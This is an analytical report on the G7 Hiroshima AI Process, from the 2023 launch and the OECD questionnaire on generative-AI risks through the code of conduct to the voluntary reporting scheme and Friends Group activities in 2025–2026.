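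Britain had published a white paper in March that avoided new legislation. At the summit, Sunak called this approach "deliberately iterative" because the technology was changing quickly, according to International Business Times UK's *The UK will lead on limiting the dangers of artificial intelligence*. The Biden administration was working with companies on its framework. In the week of the summit, Sam Altman had suggested to a Senate panel that the United States license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Japan still preferred guidelines. The EU and the United States also had their own forum, the Trade and Technology Council, whose meeting in Sweden on 30 and 31 May would overlap with the working group's first meeting.

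### How observers judged the launch

Habuka gave one of the more favourable assessments, though it rested on what the process might become. He expected agreement among the G7 leaders to strongly affect how people develop and use AI, and he thought frameworks from bodies such as the OECD could serve as benchmarks for countries writing their own rules. On this view, the leaders were right not to attempt a single set of rules. But Habuka found it unclear what cooperation would go beyond existing national policies and partnerships. In Gulf News' *The fear is that the advancements if allowed to progress unchecked*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report, he said an international standard for generative AI would be difficult because even G7 countries differ on which values are appropriate.

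The Democrat-Gazette judged that the leaders had made AI a priority but had failed to reach any significant conclusions about how to handle it. That describes the text correctly, though nobody reaches such conclusions over one lunch, and the leaders had set up a group to work on them. Sanger had given a reason to doubt that more would follow. He wrote before the summit that earlier attempts to get the G7 to take up cybersecurity, which he considered a much simpler subject, had usually ended in platitudes about "public-private partnerships". The mandate did not specify what the group should produce, which made it easy for the work on AI to end the same way.

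Srinivas objected that the members were acting on their own instead of waiting for the process to finish. He thought they might write different regulations based on shared norms, their disagreements might overwhelm the process, or they might converge on only some issues. Acting separately is not a failure if the aim is interoperability, which assumes that national rules will differ. Timing is a more serious problem. If the EU settled its law before the working group agreed on anything, the other members could adapt to that law or ignore it, but they would have little chance of changing it through the G7.

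Derrick Cogburn, a professor at American University in Washington, thought the leaders had chosen the right issues but that the pace was "much too slow". In American University's *Four Questions on AI Global Governance Following the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, he said the G7 was already behind some of its own members, above all the EU. The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU can pass laws and the G7 cannot, and a group that reported by December might finish before the AI Act did. He also believed that competition would keep AI companies from regulating themselves, a problem that faster talks on a non-binding text would not solve.

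The leaders asked for an "inclusive" process but named only the OECD and GPAI as partners. Leaders of eight other countries, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, were guests in Hiroshima, but none attended the lunch where the G7 agreed on the process. Kyoko Yoshinaga, of Georgetown University's law school, told Bloomberg that as many countries as possible should join the discussion, including lower-income ones. Srinivas thought that countries outside the G7 might respond by starting their own process. Japan later planned a session for other governments, companies, academics and civil society at a UN internet forum in Kyoto on 9 October. The ministers' interim report was due to be ready by then.

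## What the OECD's questionnaire of G7 governments found, and how ministers used it

In June 2023, Japan sent the G7 governments a questionnaire to find out what worried each of them about generative AI before they acted together. The OECD wrote up the answers over the summer. On 7 September, the digital ministers welcomed the OECD's report and, in the same statement, promised a code of conduct for organisations that develop AI. The survey gives less support for such a code than its place in the statement suggests.

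### The working group

MIC set up the working group with Japan's Digital Agency and METI on 30 May 2023. 上河辺 dates the first meeting to 31 May, a day later than the government had planned. The difference may only reflect time zones, since evening in Washington is the next morning in Tokyo. The second meeting was on 5 July.

Iida, the chair, and the other members already knew one another from the Takasaki talks, which must have saved time. There seem to be no public minutes of either meeting, so it is unclear whether the members argued over the questions or Japan wrote them itself, though whoever wrote them could have influenced the findings.

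### Who answered, and what they said

The OECD's secretariat drafted *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) in July and August. It used the OECD's own data in the first chapter to trace the development of generative AI over time and across countries, and analysed the questionnaire in the second.

The OECD describes the respondents as G7 members, meaning seven governments, plus the EU if it answered separately. Canada's privacy commissioner told parliament that the OECD had surveyed all the G7's digital and technology ministers (openparliament.ca), though officials probably filled in the forms. In their September statement, the G7 ministers credited the report to the OECD secretariat, which worked from the working group's input (G7, 2023).

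The public summaries of the answers agree with one another but give few numbers. According to 上河辺, every respondent named disinformation, and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, as a risk of generative AI. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. The Canadian commissioner listed the risks in the same order: disinformation, copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination. His account is more believable because he put privacy third, even though a privacy commissioner has some reason to emphasize it.

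The ministers listed the main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety, "amongst others". They did not present this as a ranking. The opportunities they listed were higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare, and help with the climate crisis. None of the three accounts gives the number of governments that named any of these opportunities.

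The governments also suggested joint actions. The ministers singled out one of them, research on telling AI-made false information from genuine content, which fits the worry that every respondent shared.

### What the survey can support

The survey's seven or eight answers covered more or less every G7 government, so the small number is not much of a problem for describing what those governments thought in June 2023. It matters more for the order of the list, which a single answer could change. Suppose seven of eight governments named copyright and six named privacy. If one government had left out copyright, the two would have tied.

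A bigger problem is that the governments reported their fears, and nobody measured how much harm generative AI was doing. Their unanimity about disinformation shows that it was a safe subject for joint work, but not that it was doing more damage than, say, biased hiring software. Governments also have their own reasons to worry about false information, which can make them lose elections.

The working group's members both answered the questionnaire and used the results. The report is therefore a record of the group's views and not an outside check on them, which is reasonable for an exercise meant to find common ground. The leaders' communiqué had also shaped the exercise. Disinformation, intellectual property and transparency were already on the leaders' list in May, so their reappearance in September is unsurprising. The survey added privacy, fairness, and security and safety, which were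 not on that list.

The G7's data protection authorities had already taken up privacy in their own statement on generative AI, issued on 21 June. As 上河辺 reports, they insisted that developers and providers must obey existing law and follow the main international principles of data protection. This was firmer than anything the ministers wrote in September, though the authorities were only restating companies' existing duties.

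The OECD called the results a "snapshot in time" that reflected trends in the first half of 2023. The caveat is fair for any survey of a fast-moving technology, and it matters more here because the G7 kept using the report well after the summer.

### The ministers' meeting of 7 September

The ministers met online from 8 to 9 p.m. Japan time, with the OECD and GPAI attending. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, chaired the meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's one-page summary. Eight delegations could not negotiate a text in an hour, so officials must have settled almost all of it beforehand. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) describes the aim as discussing "mid-term results".

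In April, the ministers had planned only further discussions. In the statement, they committed to writing guiding principles and an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and to presenting both to the leaders. They also wanted a wider policy framework by the end of the year, with principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. They called the framework a "living document" that they could update as the technology changed.

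The ministers also reversed two of the leaders' wording changes. They wanted guardrails "based on risks", and they again treated false information as the general problem and foreign manipulation as one case of it, which matches the governments' answers to the questionnaire. They both endorsed and welcomed the OECD report in the same statement, so the choice between those two verbs may not mean much.

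The ministers kept the old compromise on law. Each jurisdiction could apply the principles through legislation, voluntary commitments, other instruments or some mixture.

### From generative AI to advanced AI systems

The questionnaire covered generative AI, the subject the leaders had asked for talks on, but the ministers wrote mostly about "advanced AI systems, with a focus on foundation models and generative AI". Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, as Gianclaudio Malgieri and Gautam Kamath explain in *Generative AI: Global Governance and the Risk-Based Approach* (2023), a report for the Brussels research centre CERRE. The European Parliament had used the term in its position on the AI Act in June.

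"Generative" describes what a system produces, while "foundation model" describes how developers build it and what others can do with it. A bank might adapt a foundation model to flag suspicious payments. That system would pose little risk of disinformation because it produces no articles or pictures, but it could still treat some customers unfairly or expose their data. The ministers did not define "advanced", and a survey about generative AI cannot show that governments had the same worries, ranked in the same order, about this wider group of systems.

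The change of term also moved attention towards developers. The ministers recognised that everyone who makes or uses AI shares responsibility for its risks, but they called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", citing the technology's rapid improvement. They used the survey for the list of risks and the idea of joint research on false information, but did not give it as a reason for a code.

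The ministers then listed ten things that principles for developers "could include". The list is easy to compare with the four risks in the Canadian commissioner's ranking and with the eleven items in the code that the G7 adopted the following month.

| Risk, in the commissioner's order | Ministers' ten items, 7 September | Eleven headings of the code, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Watermarking or other ways to identify AI-made content | Much the same, "where technically feasible" |
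| Copyright | None | Protect intellectual property (item 11) |
| Privacy | Privacy policies, as part of risk management | Privacy policies, and protect personal data (item 11) |
| Bias and discrimination | Not named | Not named |

About half of the ten items concern safety, security and risk management. They include taking safety measures before deployment, fixing vulnerabilities afterwards, and guarding against cyberattacks and insider threats. The rest include publishing a model's limits, sharing information and working on technical standards. No item covers copyright, the second risk in the ranking. The ministers wrote only that they would "continue to consider" intellectual property and data protection.

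So the questionnaire does not explain the contents of the list very well. Malgieri and Kamath write that the later principles and code were based on drafts from the EU and the United States. The idea of a code also predated the survey, since Margrethe Vestager announced plans for a voluntary code of conduct on AI at the Trade and Technology Council's meeting in Sweden on 31 May, before Japan sent out its questions.

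The ministers' approach is still defensible, because developers are well placed to reduce several of the risks that governments named. They can mark their models' output, test for bias and report what a model does badly, which a deployer often cannot do alone. The OECD also found concerns about security and safety, although these are not among the commissioner's top four. The survey is consistent with a code for developers, but it is about equally consistent with an agreement on copyright, or with a joint programme against disinformation and no code.

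The ministers also chose a mild remedy for the risk everyone agreed on. In July, GPAI had published a proposal that developers should show a reliable way to detect a foundation model's output before releasing the model to the public. This would have let anyone check whether a given text or picture came from that model. The ministers listed detection as one thing developers might do, but did not make it a condition of release.

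### What followed

The G7 leaders issued a statement on the process on 30 October, the day the principles and the code came out. In it, they also looked forward to the British AI safety summit, which opened two days later. Under the code's new eleventh and final item, developers were asked to take appropriate measures on the data they feed into their systems and to protect personal data and intellectual property. This item brought the second and third risks from the questionnaire into the code.

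The ministers completed the wider framework on 1 December, and the leaders approved it that month. In the Japanese text, the framework's first element is the OECD report, which was based on a survey of opinion from early summer. The principles come after it. The G7 presented the risks and opportunities described in the report as a basis for its common understanding and future work.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for ways to monitor how organisations applied the code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The resulting reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025. Participating organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to watermarking, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. MIC's guide for participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), describes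 the scheme as organisations checking and reporting their own compliance.

Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025, and 25 had by 1 May 2026. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Nine were Japanese and seven American. The guide lists none as British, French or Italian, and it does not list Meta. One participant was a preparatory school in South Korea, which suggests that almost anyone can join and that some large developers have chosen not to.

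Five new participants in almost a year is slow growth. On 28 May 2026, partly to attract small firms, the OECD replaced the free-text questionnaire with a version that includes multiple-choice questions. By then, 57 organisations had declared that they would take part. Interest has increased, but declaring an intention to take part is not the same as submitting a report, and easier questions may produce less informative answers.

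Japan has also tried to bring more governments into the process. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of countries that support the process, which had 59 members by November 2025, according to MIC's *国際動向報告* (2025). About 40 countries and regions attended the group's first in-person meeting, which Iida chaired in Tokyo in February 2025, according to MIC's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). The second took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. According to an archive's AI-generated summary of MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 66 countries and regions and 38 partner organisations took part.

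In Tokyo, the members announced an action plan of voluntary activities for the following year, such as workshops and seminars. One activity is a study of how the reporting scheme fits with national frameworks, which is close to what the ministers had wanted in Takasaki. MIC's outline of the plan, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists MIC, Singapore's media development authority and the South Korean school as participants in the study. Those three seem unlikely to bring about mutual recognition of AI assessments between Europe and the United States.

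At their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised reporting scheme and welcomed the action plan. They also agreed that experts should keep discussing how to detect AI-generated content, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). In September 2023, their predecessors had given detection as their main example of joint research.

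### A shared baseline, or little change

One can read these results as governments slowly building a common baseline. They disagreed about law but agreed on a list of risks, then on eleven things developers should do, and then on 39 questions. OpenAI and Hitachi now answer the same questions in the same place, which they did not do in 2023. The process has also had some effect on national policy. According to MIC's guide, Japan's guidelines for AI businesses take account of it. In 2025, Canada produced a toolkit to help small firms apply the code, and identified three of the eleven items as especially hard for them: assessing risks before deployment, monitoring for problems afterwards, and working with technical standards.

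Malgieri and Kamath were more doubtful about such projects in general. They warned in November 2023 that many international AI initiatives risk a lack of follow-through and can be judged only later, by what governments and companies do to implement them. That is the right test for the Hiroshima process too, although their warning was not a judgment of it, as it had published its code only a month before.

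By that test, the process has been better at producing reports than at showing that companies changed their behaviour. The G7 followed up the code with a reporting system, which several leading developers use. But participation is voluntary, the companies report on themselves, and some might well have published similar information anyway. Showing that the code mattered would require cases in which a company began testing a model, or held one back, because of it, and neither the number of participants nor praise from ministers is evidence of that. Where governments wanted to compel companies, they used their own laws, as the EU did when it adopted the AI Act in June 2024.

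Most of the code of conduct came from sources other than the OECD report. The report made a smaller but clearer contribution: it gave the governments a shared list of concerns when they had no agreed policy, and it added privacy and fairness to the topics their leaders had chosen.
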